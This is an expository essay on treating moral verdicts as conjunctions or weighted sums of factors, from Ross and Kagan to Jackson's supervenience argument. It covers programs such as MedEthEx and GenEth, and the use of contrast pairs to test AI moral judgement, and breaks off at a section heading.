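# Moral judgements as conjunctions of factors, and their use in testing AI

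## Factors, conjunctions and verdicts

In ethics, a factor is a feature of a case that can bear on whether an act is right or wrong. Breaking a promise is a factor, and so is saving someone from drowning. A conjunction uses "and" to join claims that particular factors are present or absent, as in "the agent broke a promise, and nobody was in danger, and the other person had not let the agent off". People often defend their moral judgements with such lists. Philosophers disagree about how the items combine into a verdict. Some look for strict rules, some for weights that add up, and some for reasons that hold until a stronger one defeats them. Others deny that there is any fixed pattern.

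The dispute has a practical use in AI research. To test how a language model (an AI system that produces text) judges moral cases, a researcher can write a short story, change one fact in it, and see whether the model's answer changes when it should. To know whether the answer should change, the researcher needs a view about which facts matter and how they combine.

### Lists of factors

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross gave an early list of factors in *What Makes Right Acts Right* (1930), and introductions to ethics still teach it. He considered someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Ross had no doubt that this person may break it. By Ross's account, Immanuel Kant's theory forbids this because it allows no exception to promise-keeping to relieve distress. G. E. Moore's theory, on which the only duty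 is to produce as much good as possible, permits it, but also permits breaking promises for far too little gain. If keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, Moore's theory requires breaking it. Ross thought only a much greater difference could justify that.

On Ross's own account two duties bear on the case, one to keep promises and one to relieve distress, and in these circumstances the duty to relieve distress is the more pressing. He sorted such duties into seven kinds, "without claiming completeness or finality" for the division:

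- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that a person makes by entering a conversation
- reparation: making up for one's own wrongful acts
- gratitude: returning the services that others have done one
- justice: preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that does not fit people's merits
- beneficence: improving the condition of others
- self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence
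- non-maleficence: not injuring others, which Ross held to be more binding than beneficence

Ross called these *prima facie* duties. Keeping a promise would be the agent's actual duty if the act were not also of some other morally significant kind, such as failing to prevent an accident. He apologised for the Latin because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant an objective fact about one element of the situation. Philosophers now often use the term *pro tanto* reason for a consideration that counts for or against an act but that others can outweigh. *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2023) explains that each of the seven duties always has some moral weight but none always has priority.

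In *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (1992), Shelly Kagan put the idea in a more general form. Suppose a woman is drowning and the agent can row out and save her. The good result of saving her is one morally relevant factor. If the agent must steal a boat to reach her, the violation of the owner's rights is another. If she is the agent's wife, a special obligation to her may be a third. Whether the act is forbidden or required is, in Kagan's words, "a function of these various factors". He intends this as a claim about what makes the act right or wrong. People need not consider the factors when they decide what to do, although he thinks they often do.

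Kagan groups the plausible factors under four heads:

- Overall goodness of results, which depends in turn on matters such as how well off people are and, some argue, how equally.
- General constraints, such as the prohibition on harming people, which can forbid an act even when its results would be good. A constraint may have a threshold at which it gives way, for example when the alternative is nuclear war. Absolutists set the threshold infinitely high.
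- Special obligations, which come from the agent's own history and circumstances. Promises are the most familiar source.
- Options, which are permissions to pursue one's own projects when one could do more good some other way. Kagan traces them to the cost that the sacrifice would impose on the agent.

In this vocabulary, a consequentialist is someone who gives weight in its own right only to the goodness of results. Kagan distinguishes factors from what he calls foundations, the theories that explain why a factor matters. Two people may have identical lists of factors even if one thinks promises matter because rational bargainers would agree on a rule about them, and the other thinks they matter because such a rule has the best results. They would still have to settle the exact content of each factor and which factors outweigh which others. The word "function" leaves open how the factors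 combine, and Kagan had elsewhere attacked the assumption that they simply add up.

The idea has since entered the teaching of AI safety through Dan Hendrycks's course Introduction to ML Safety, a project of the Center for AI Safety (*Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*). In *Machine Ethics*, a set of lecture slides for the course, Hendrycks writes that "Ethical theories are a function of underlying normative factors". His short list of factors has Kagan's four categories, with "intrinsic goods" in place of good results. A longer list runs from wellbeing, knowledge and beauty through lying and promises to duties to oneself, and ends with the interactions of all these. Much of it matches the headings in Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998), which Hendrycks lists among his references in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024).

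Hendrycks concludes from this that, although nobody knows which ethical theory people will accept in future, engineers can prepare by improving how neural networks represent the factors. A system that recognises the factors well would be ready for any theory, provided that the factors stay much the same from one theory to the next. But even a system that could recognise every promise and every danger would still need a function that turns them into a verdict, and supplying that function is a large part of the work.

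### Describing a case and settling it

The claim that a conjunction of facts can describe any case is easy to confuse with the claim that a verdict follows from a conjunction of a few factors.

The claim about description is nearly trivial, since a writer can always add another "and". Harry Gensler (2017), in *Introduction to Logic*, makes it precise. He counts a property as universal if one can state it without evaluative words, proper names or pointer words such as "I" and "this". "Stealing a new computer from one's neighbour" is a universal property, as is "an act whose agent has blue eyes", but "stealing Pat's computer" is not, because it contains a name. Gensler calls the conjunction of all an act's universal properties its complete description in universal terms. He then derives a moral principle from an assumption that, he says, almost all moral philosophers share: if it is all right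 for you to do something to another person, it would be all right for that person to do it to you in a case with exactly the same complete description.

A verdict does follow from a conjunction of factors if the conjunction includes everything about the act, down to the colour of the agent's eyes. In *Moral Argument*, Jonathan Bennett (1960) discusses the complaint that principles this detailed are "true but trivial", because anyone can turn any judgement into a universal principle by describing the act in full and adding "and whatever is like that is wrong". Bennett therefore requires a principle to mention some but not all of the non-moral characteristics of the case. He concedes that even such a principle might be so detailed that it never applies to a second act, and he turns instead to what happens when a critic challenges a short principle.

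If the exchange Bennett describes were about promises, someone might condemn an act because it broke a promise and all promise-breaking is wrong. The critic brings up the friend who could prevent an accident. The speaker can insist that breaking the promise would be wrong there too, or can restrict the principle to cases in which nobody is in danger. The critic then describes a promisee who has said that the promise no longer matters, and the speaker adds another clause. The critic might next describe a promise made at gunpoint. Bennett points out that this argument need never be lost by the speaker, who can always accept the awkward verdict or add a clause. But the clause that saves the principle may cite something the speaker is ashamed to call morally relevant, such as, to use Bennett's example, the colour of the agent's skin.

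Writers disagree about whether the clauses end after a handful of factors. One of Hendrycks's slides gives the crudest version of the view that they do. It compares deontology, the ethics of duties and constraints, to checking if-statements in a computer program, such as "if x lied, then x is immoral". Ross would have disagreed, although he supplied the list of duties. He thought that an act that keeps a promise is prima facie right whatever else is true of it, just as an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its other properties. But whether the act is actually right "depends on its whole nature and not on any element in it". In a footnote he admits that this is an overstatement, since many things about an act make no difference, but he adds that nobody may dismiss any of them unexamined. He also did not believe that any principle leads from the prima facie duties to a verdict.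 He compared the final judgement to judging the beauty of a poem, which no one deduces from the poem's particular merits and faults.

### The promise example

A small example makes it possible to compare the rival views. An agent has made a promise to another person, the promisee. That much stays fixed, and three facts vary:

- B: the agent breaks the promise.
- E: keeping the promise would leave someone in serious danger.
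- R: the promisee has released the agent from the promise.

B and E come from Ross's case of the friend and the accident. The word "serious" in E reflects his view that a slight gain does not justify breaking a promise. The example also assumes that nothing else in the situation matters morally, that helping would require little sacrifice from the agent, and that an agent who breaks the promise when someone is in danger does so to help. Three yes-or-no facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases.

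| Case | B: agent breaks promise | E: keeping it leaves someone in danger | R: promisee has released agent | Verdict on what the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | not wrong |
| 2 | no | no | yes | not wrong |
| 3 | no | yes | no | wrong |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | wrong |
| 5 | yes | no | no | wrong |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | not wrong |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | not wrong |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | not wrong |

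Case 5 is the ordinary broken promise. In cases 3 and 4 the agent keeps the promise and leaves someone in danger, though in case 4 the promise is not binding and so gives the agent no excuse. Ross supports the verdict on case 3 when he writes that people sometimes think themselves "morally obliged" to break a promise to relieve distress, but the verdict is open to challenge. On Kant's view, as Ross reports it, cases 3 and 7 would swap verdicts. And if helping required a great sacrifice, someone who believes in options, in Kagan's sense, might say that the agent in case 3 was permitted but not required to break the promise.

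The words that join factors have fixed meanings here. "Not" reverses a factor: "not E" is true in cases 1, 2, 5 and 6. "And" requires both of its parts to be true, so "B and not E" holds in cases 5 and 6, and "B and not E and not R" holds in case 5 alone. "Or" requires at least one part to be true and allows both, so "B or E" holds in every case from 3 to 8. With these three words one can sum up all the wrong cases in a line:

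wrong = (B and not E and not R) or (E and not B)

R is missing from the second bracket because release makes no difference once the agent has kept the promise and left someone in danger.

A verdict function is a rule that assigns a verdict, such as wrong or not wrong, to every combination of factors. The last column of the table is one verdict function. Each of the eight cases could have either verdict, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible columns. Two people can therefore agree about which factors matter and still disagree about nearly every verdict. With *n* factors there are 2ⁿ cases and 2 to the power 2ⁿ verdict functions, so adding a fourth factor raises the number of functions to 65,536.

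The column also has the same entry, "not wrong", for cases 6 and 7, although the duty to keep the promise remains only in case 7. There the danger outweighs the duty, but Ross insists that people in this position "do not for a moment cease to recognize" it. In case 6 the promisee has cancelled the duty.

A contrast pair is two scenarios that differ in exactly one factor. Cases 5 and 6 are a contrast pair for R, as are cases 7 and 8, but the verdict changes only in the first pair. The table contains twelve contrast pairs, four for each factor. The verdict changes in three of the four pairs for B, three for E, and only one for R. Hendrycks's slides show something close to a contrast pair, with two reasons for declining a request to walk a dog. The good reason is that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, and the bad one is that the neighbours do not walk theirs. The example illustrates the deontology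 part of the ETHICS dataset, which *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced.

Such a table helps someone testing an AI system because it shows, before the test begins, which changes to a story should change the answer. Suppose that a system calls an act wrong if and only if the agent breaks a promise. It answers cases 1 and 5 correctly, so a tester who tried only those two stories would find no fault with it. If the tester adds a sentence to case 5 in which the promisee says "don't worry about it", the correct answer becomes "not wrong", but the system still answers "wrong". Over the whole table, it is right in three cases out of eight. Pairs of cases with the same verdict are useful too. According to the table, the danger in cases 7 and 8 determines the verdict with or without the release, so a system that condemns the agent in case 7 and excuses the agent in case 8 has mistakenly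 treated the release as decisive.

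## The case for rules made of conjunctions

The formula for the promise example joins two conjunctions with "or". Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, a list of conjunctions any one of which is enough for the verdict. Rules in this form have an advantage over the bare if-statements on Hendrycks's slide, because whatever verdicts a person gives over a finite set of yes-or-no factors, some rule of this form reproduces all of them.

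### Every table has a rule

The promise table shows why. Its wrong cases are 3, 4 and 5. For each of them, write down the state of all three factors:

- case 3: not B and E and not R
- case 4: not B and E and R
- case 5: B and not E and not R

Each conjunction is true in its own case and false in the other seven, because every other case differs from it on at least one factor. Joining the three with "or" therefore gives a statement that is true only in cases 3, 4 and 5, which matches the last column of the table. We can do the same for any set of verdicts over *n* factors by writing a conjunction for each wrong case and joining them with "or". If the table has no wrong cases, the rule can be "B and not B", which is never true.

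The rule often has a shorter version. The conjunctions for cases 3 and 4 differ only in R, so R makes no difference there and the two collapse into "E and not B". Case 5 cannot merge with anything, because changing any one of its factors leads to case 1, 6 or 7, none of which is wrong. The result is the formula given earlier:

wrong = (B and not E and not R) or (E and not B)

Critics like Bennett attack a rule by adding facts that reverse the verdict. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) add a second reversal to the case of a promise broken to save a life. Many more people died as a result, and the act seems wrong again. A defender of conjunctions can accept both reversals. If B stands for "the act broke a promise", S for "breaking the promise saved a life" and M for "breaking it led to many more deaths", the rule is that the act is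 wrong if (B and not S) or (B and M). Rules of this form need no special treatment for interactions, in which the difference one factor makes depends on which others are present.

Such a rule is also easy to inspect. A reader can check one clause without understanding the rest, and the clause that applies to a case also explains the verdict, for example that the agent kept a promise while someone was in serious danger.

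### How long the rule can get

A single conjunction can express only a few of the possible verdict functions. With three factors, each factor can appear as it stands, appear with "not", or be left out, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conjunctions, counting the empty one that holds in every case. But there are 256 verdict functions. Even the promise table, which has three wrong cases, can't be expressed as a single conjunction, because a conjunction over three factors holds in one, two, four or eight cases, depending on how many factors it leaves out. With ten factors there are 59,049 conjunctions and 2¹⁰²⁴ verdict functions, a number with 309 digits.

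Allowing "or" closes the gap, but the list of conjunctions can become very long. Suppose that an act is wrong exactly when it has at least five of ten minor faults. A conjunction that covers an act with only five faults must require all five and no others. If it left one out, it would also cover an act with only the other four, which is not wrong. So each of the 252 possible sets of five faults needs its own conjunction. A rule with weights can replace the whole list by giving each fault one point and counting an act as wrong if it has five or more points.

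A parity rule needs more conjunctions. It makes an act wrong if the number of factors present is odd. Changing any one factor changes the verdict, so a conjunction that left out a factor would also cover cases that aren't wrong. Half of the 2ⁿ cases are wrong, and each needs its own conjunction, so the rule needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ conjunctions, or 512 for ten factors. No verdict function needs more than this, because the cases can always be sorted into 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in the last factor, and one conjunction is enough for the wrong cases in each pair.

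The promise table contains a small parity rule, though nobody proposes that morality is a parity rule over ten factors. When the promisee has not released the agent (cases 1, 3, 5 and 7), the act is wrong if exactly one of B and E holds. Danger turns breaking the promise from wrong to right and keeping it from right to wrong, so the two wrong cases need separate clauses.

Few verdict functions can be written as short rules. With ten factors, there are at most 59,049⁶⁴ ways to fill a list of 64 conjunctions, which is enough for fewer than one in 700 of the verdict functions. Every verdict function has a rule, but logic gives no reason to expect a short one. Someone who hopes to capture promise-keeping or medical ethics in a handful of clauses is assuming that moral verdicts are much more orderly than a verdict function picked at random. That assumption is reasonable, but only actual moral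 cases can show whether it is true.

### Jackson's argument

The proof from the table covers only a finite list of factors. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), the philosopher Frank Jackson gave an argument with the same structure but without that limit. Its premise is that moral facts supervene on other facts, which means that if two possible worlds are exactly alike in everything that one can describe without moral words, they are also alike morally. Gensler's assumption about acts with the same complete description is closely related. The premise has wide support. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, who reject Jackson's conclusion, remark in *Naturalism and Normativity* that even Jonathan Dancy, a radical critic of moral principles, accepts supervenience.

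The argument then goes as follows:

1. Consider every wrong act in every possible world. For each one, write a complete description of the act and its world in non-moral terms. Call these descriptions D1, D2, D3 and so on.
2. Join them all with "or" and call the result D.
3. If an act is wrong, it satisfies D, because its own description is on the list.
4. If an act satisfies D, it matches some wrong act in every non-moral respect. By supervenience, it is wrong as well.
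5. So "wrong" and D apply to exactly the same acts in every possible world.

The same steps work for "right", "unjust" or any other moral predicate. Jackson concludes that moral properties are descriptive properties. As Suikkanen explains in *Non-Naturalism*, Jackson is arguing against the view that moral properties are something extra. On that view, a God who had made all the natural features of the first world would still have to add the moral properties and the laws linking them to the natural ones.

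Jackson's D is a disjunctive normal form with possible worlds in place of the rows of a table. There are presumably infinitely many possible worlds. Brandom points out in notes on the argument that Jackson therefore allows D to be infinitely long and does not assume that any step-by-step procedure could list its members.

The argument is disputed. Williamson, in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences* (2001), objects that the match between moral and descriptive properties follows only from stronger supervenience claims than the one Jackson cites, and that these are more doubtful. Campbell Brown, in *A New and Improved Supervenience Argument for Ethical Descriptivism* (2011), objects that Jackson's argument begins and ends with claims about the world but relies on unnecessary steps about language, and offers a version without them. Other critics accept that D exists but argue that the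 acts on the list may have no natural pattern in common, a view that *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defends in a limited form.

Even if Jackson is right, an engineer who needs a rule cannot use D. Each item on the list describes an entire world, so nobody could establish that a real case fits one. To decide whether a description belongs on the list, one must already know whether the act in it is wrong. D also doesn't separate the facts that matter from the rest, since a description includes the colour of the agent's eyes as well as the danger to the drowning woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* notes that a supervenience claim states that moral and other properties vary together but does not explain why.

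An engineer can use the premise that if two acts deserve different verdicts, some non-moral fact about them must differ. A computer can look for pairs of cases that have the same entry for every factor on a short list but that people judge differently. It follows from the premise that, for each such pair, either one of the judgements is mistaken or the list is missing something.

### Learning clauses from judged cases

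The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have built programs that learn rules of this kind. With MedEthEx, they tried to supply a procedure for deciding between conflicting prima facie duties, which Ross had thought impossible. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the program, which deals with one dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

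Three duties bear on the choice: to avoid harm (nonmaleficence), to do good (beneficence) and to respect the patient's autonomy. An expert scores each action on each duty from −2, a serious violation, to +2, the greatest satisfaction. The program then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. Four judged cases served as training:

| The patient refuses | Better action | Harm avoided | Good done | Autonomy |
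|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| a medicine that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| safe surgery for a large growth on his face, because depression has resigned him to being an outcast | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

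For each of these the program also made a negative example by swapping the two actions. It then used inductive logic programming, a technique that looks for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. According to the rule it found, one action is better than the other if at least one of these conjunctions holds:

- its score for autonomy is higher by at least 3
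- its scores are lower by no more than 1 for avoiding harm, 3 for doing good and 1 for autonomy
- its score for avoiding harm is higher by at least 1, and its score for autonomy is lower by no more than 2
- its score for doing good is higher by at least 3, and its score for autonomy is lower by no more than 2

In ordinary language, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit.

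The rule covers much more than the cases it was learned from. In the rumours case, compared with trying again, accepting the refusal did better on autonomy and no worse on harm. Yet the conjunction that covers this case also accepts an action that does slightly worse than the alternative on both. The program set the limits that low because no negative example ruled them out. Anderson and colleagues call this "somewhat speculative" and say that the program will tighten a clause if a counterexample turns up.

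Harm and lost benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, so the dilemma has only 18 possible cases and all of them can be checked. The rule, learned from four judgements, recommends trying again in seven cases and accepting the refusal in the other eleven. Those judgements came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The result therefore shows that a short rule fits their view of this dilemma, but not that other ethicists share that view.

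The Andersons' later program, GenEth, applies the same method to other dilemmas. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, define a moral principle as a disjunctive normal form whose conjunctions set lower limits on the differences between two actions. One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. The program learned from it like this:

1. There is an object ahead, and the driver moves into another lane, which is clear. The ethicist says that the car should leave the driver in control, which respects the driver's autonomy better by 2 points and is equal in other ways.
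2. The program starts with limits so low that they admit every comparison, including the negative example in which taking control comes out better. It raises the limits until they exclude that example. The rule is now that an action is better if its autonomy score is lower by no more than 1.
3. In the next case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Here the ethicist wants the car to take control, although that scores 2 points lower for autonomy. The existing rule gives the wrong answer.
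4. The program goes back to the lowest limits and raises them again. This time no single conjunction covers both judgements, so it adds a second one with an "or". An action is now better if it keeps to the lane better by at least 1, or if it is lower by no more than 1 on both lane-keeping and autonomy.

After six cases the rule had five conjunctions. An action is better than the alternative if it meets the condition in any row:

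| Condition | Training cases that meet it |
|---|---|
| It keeps to the lane better by at least 1. | Take control from the weaving driver. |
| It prevents a collision better by at least 1. | Take control when there is a hay bale ahead and another vehicle close behind. |
| It prevents imminent harm to people better by at least 1. | Take control when the driver is not braking for a person in the road. Leave control with a driver who is speeding to a hospital. The hay bale case fits here too. |
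| It keeps to the speed limit better by at least 1, and is lower by no more than 1 on preventing imminent harm. | Take control from a driver who is greatly exceeding the limit for no apparent reason. |
| It is lower by no more than 1 on each of lane-keeping, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm. | Leave control with the driver who moves into a clear lane. |

Some of this is sensible. The condition about the speed limit, for example, leaves room for the drive to the hospital. But suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and the car could miss her only by taking control and swerving out of its lane. The rule then ranks each action above the other. Taking control is better by the third row because it prevents harm, and leaving the driver in control is better by the first row because the car stays in its lane.

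None of the six cases set lane-keeping against someone's safety, so the program did not have to limit the first row. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system would face, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. Someone would first have to think of the pedestrian, but once the ethicist added that case, the program would have to restrict the row about lane-keeping, much as Bennett's speaker adds a clause when the critic produces a counterexample.

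Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and driving. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and in every dilemma most of the five agreed with it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%, and the lowest agreement by any one ethicist was 75%. Also, 60% of the questions were training cases, on which the program gives the answer it learned. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the trainer's judgements, and only the remaining 40% tests whether the rule extends to new cases. The ethicists disagreed most about treatment refusals,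 the dilemma for which MedEthEx had found a simple rule.

A later system shows how much a learned rule can change with each example. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) trained a customer-service chatbot on small sets of facts labelled "unethical" or "not unethical". After one bad example, the program's rule classed every answer as unethical. After an acceptable answer backed by evidence, the program narrowed the rule to answers without supporting evidence. Two further examples led it to add a clause against spreading false beliefs. At that point the rule had no clause against exploiting a customer's emotions, because the trainer had labelled one answer that did so as acceptable, even though Dyoub and colleagues call it unethical to manipulate customers by provoking fear or sadness.

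### Double effect as a joint test

Programmers can also write the conjunction themselves, taking it from moral philosophy. The best-known candidate is the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be impermissible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*).

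Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, turn this into a test for software that plans sequences of actions. A plan is permissible if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. No action in the plan is bad in itself.
2. The agent's goal includes something good.
3. The goal includes nothing bad.
4. Nothing bad is a means to the goal.
5. The final outcome has positive value overall.

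The plan must meet every condition to be permissible, so permissibility is a single conjunction. Impermissibility is a list of possible failures joined by "or", because failing any one condition is enough.

They try the test on two well-known cases. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to switch it to a track where it will kill one. The plan to pull the lever passes. Pulling a lever is not bad in itself, the goal is to save the five, and their survival outweighs one death. For the fourth condition, the program works out what would happen if the one death were not an effect of the plan. The five would still survive, so the death is not a means of saving them. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. This plan fails the first condition because the programmers have marked pushing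 as bad. It also fails the fourth, because the tram kills the five if the program removes the fact that the man is lying dead on the track.

The rule of double effect has only five conditions, but a short conjunction can include a condition that takes a large calculation to check. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking whether a plan satisfies the rule is co-NP-complete, which means that, as far as anyone knows, the time required can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. The fourth condition causes this, because an effect may occur several times in a plan, and the program may have to try removing every combination of those occurrences.

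The result also depends on how the facts are coded. The footbridge model has a single entry for the man being dead on the track. Strictly, his body stops the tram, and would do so even if he survived. If the model recorded his position and his death separately, removing the death would leave his body on the track and the five would live. The death would then no longer count as a means, and the plan would pass the fourth condition unless the programmers had also marked his being on the track as bad. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, a standing criticism of double effect, and the programmers settle it implicitly when they choose how to divide up the facts.

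The program's fifth condition is also weaker than traditional statements, which require the good to outweigh the bad sufficiently. It only requires a total above zero, so if each life counts as one point, a plan that killed four people as a side effect of saving five would pass.

### Reasons from prime implicants and prime implicates

A rule made of conjunctions can also show why it gives a verdict. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* uses two notions from logic to find these reasons. A prime implicant is a conjunction that guarantees the verdict but would no longer do so if any part were removed. Each one that holds in the case is treated as a sufficient reason. A prime implicate is a statement made with "or" that must be true whenever the verdict is, but would no longer have to be if any part were removed. The paper uses prime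 implicates to find necessary reasons, the facts without which the verdict would have been different.

The promise example is small enough to work out by hand. The prime implicants of "wrong" are the two bracketed conjunctions in the formula. There are four prime implicates:

- B or E
- E or not R
- not B or not E
- not B or not R

If the act is wrong, all four are true. To find the necessary reasons in a particular case, Lindner and Möllney remove whatever is false in it and keep the rest. In case 5, the ordinary broken promise, nobody is in danger, so "B or E" shrinks to B. The others shrink to "not R" and "not E". The act is wrong because the agent broke the promise, because nobody was in danger and because the promisee had not released the agent, and changing any one of these facts would change the verdict. In case 4, where the agent keeps a promise that no longer binds and leaves someone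 in danger, only "E" and "not B" remain, so the explanation correctly leaves out the release. A tester finds the same single facts by running through the contrast pairs for a case.

Lindner and Möllney prefer explanations that cite a necessary part of a sufficient reason, an idea they adapt from J. L. Mackie's theory of causes. In their example, a tram will kill one person unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards another. Under a principle that forbids causing harm, their program outputs the explanation that pulling the lever is impermissible because it would cause the second person's death. But if pulling the lever would kill both people, either death is enough to make the act impermissible and neither is necessary, so the program finds no explanation of the kind they prefer. Similarly, in case 8 of the promise table, either the release or the danger would have been enough to excuse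 breaking the promise, so the verdict does not depend on either one alone.

*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) uses the method to compare two plans. A care robot can get Frank, an elderly man, to exercise either by begging him or by lying that its owners will scrap it if he does not stay healthy. The paper's system explains that the plan with the lie is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the plan with the begging is permissible because begging him is not bad.

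These explanations are accurate about the rule, but they may not be the reasons a person would want to hear. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. Telling the friend "I visit you because visiting is not bad" would be a poor explanation, even if it correctly states why a program permitted the visit. The method was also slow, taking several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to explain a verdict under double effect, even for the small tram example. Both teams still had to test their explanations on users.

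### Who chose the factors?

An obvious objection to all these programs is that somebody decided beforehand what they would count as morally relevant. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) raise a version of this objection to machines built around a single moral theory. They imagine a kitchen robot whose obese owner asks for another batch of chocolate muffins. A robot designed by egoists, for whom only the owner's satisfaction counts, bakes the muffins, while one designed by utilitarians refuses because of the cost to everyone else's health care. Both robots may reason flawlessly, but their designers determined what each would do by choosing what it should take into account.

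Anderson and Anderson reply that GenEth starts with no list of factors, and the ethicist introduces them case by case. If two cases have identical scores on every factor so far but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist must either name a new factor on which the cases differ or accept that an existing factor is present to a greater degree in one of them. This requirement applies Jackson's premise on a small scale. In the hay bale case, for example, the program had to widen the scale for imminent harm. Anderson and Anderson add that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right.

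The reply answers the charge that programmers fix the list in advance, but the promise example shows its limits. Suppose the ethicist had never thought of release and had listed only B and E. Cases 5 and 6 would then look identical, since in both the agent breaks a promise and nobody is in danger. Because their verdicts differ, the program would report a contradiction, and the ethicist would have to come up with R. But no other contrast pair for R could reveal that it was missing, because this is the only one in which the verdict changes. An ethicist who never entered a case like case 6 would get a rule that fitted every example but made it wrong to break a promise even after being released from it.

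The program also cannot determine which new factor is the right one, because any fact that differs between the two stories will remove the contradiction, including one that Bennett's speaker would be ashamed to mention. And people make most of the moral judgements when they assign the scores, before the program applies its rule. With MedEthEx, a health worker must first decide whether a refusal of treatment is fully autonomous, which depends on whether the patient understands the situation and is free from outside pressure, pain and irrational fear.

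## The case for weighing factors

In the example of the ten minor faults, a points total replaced 252 conjunctions. The additive model treats all moral verdicts in the same way. Each factor has a fixed weight, positive if it counts for the act and negative if it counts against. The weights of the factors that are present add up to a score, and the act is wrong if the score falls below a threshold. If xᵢ is 1 when factor *i* is present and 0 when it is absent, wᵢ is its weight and *t* is the threshold, then:

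wrong if and only if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ < t

Keeling (2021) rejects the additive model of reasons in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, but calls it one of the most influential accounts of how reasons determine what people ought to do.

### Why weights appeal

The model fits the experience of making a hard choice. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and then comes across an accident feels pulled in opposite directions. In the model's sum, the broken promise lowers the score and the rescue raises it. Even when the rescue outweighs the promise, the promise still counts toward the total. Ross insisted that an outweighed duty keeps its weight, which a bare verdict doesn't show.

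The model also needs few parameters. Ten factors, each present or absent, make 1,024 possible cases, but ten weights and a threshold are enough to produce a verdict on every one.

Fixed weights would also justify the common practice in ethics of drawing a general conclusion from a single contrast pair. If a factor has the same weight in every case, one well-chosen pair is enough to find that weight. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) describes the best-known example, from James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does it, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by while he dies. Neither man seems to have behaved worse. Rachels infers that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance, so it can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

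### Why no weights fit the promise table

Take the four promise cases without R, the promisee's release. Let *b* be the weight of B (the agent breaks the promise) and *e* the weight of E (keeping it would leave someone in danger). The verdicts in the table require the following:

- case 1, neither B nor E, not wrong: 0 ≥ t
- case 7, both B and E, not wrong: b + e ≥ t
- case 3, E only, wrong: e < t
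- case 5, B only, wrong: b < t

Adding the lines for cases 1 and 7 gives b + e ≥ 2t, but adding those for cases 3 and 5 gives b + e < 2t, and no numbers satisfy both. The proof holds for any threshold, and the weight of R doesn't matter because R is absent from all four cases.

This is the small parity rule in the promise table, which logicians call exclusive-or, meaning one factor or the other but not both. The four cases can be drawn as the corners of a square, with B on the horizontal axis and E on the vertical. Weights and a threshold divide the square with a straight line, and the acts on one side count as wrong. But the two wrong cases are at diagonally opposite corners, so any straight line that puts both on the same side also puts at least one other corner there.

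A verdict function is linearly separable if some set of weights and a threshold reproduces it. With two factors, 14 of the 16 verdict functions are linearly separable, and the exceptions are exclusive-or and its negation. With three factors, 104 of 256 are, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536. So weights can express many more verdict functions than single conjunctions can, but the share of functions they can express falls quickly as the number of factors grows.

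A factor with a fixed weight always moves the score in the same direction, so adding it can change verdicts from "not wrong" to "wrong" or from "wrong" to "not wrong", but not both. Breaking the promise does both, so no fixed weights fit the table. It makes the act wrong when nobody is in danger (case 1 to case 5) and stops it being wrong when someone is (case 3 to case 7). Weights can also fail without such a reversal. If an act is wrong only when P and Q are both present or T and U are both present, adding a factor never makes a wrong act not wrong, but an argument like the one above shows that no weights fit.

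### Changing the factors

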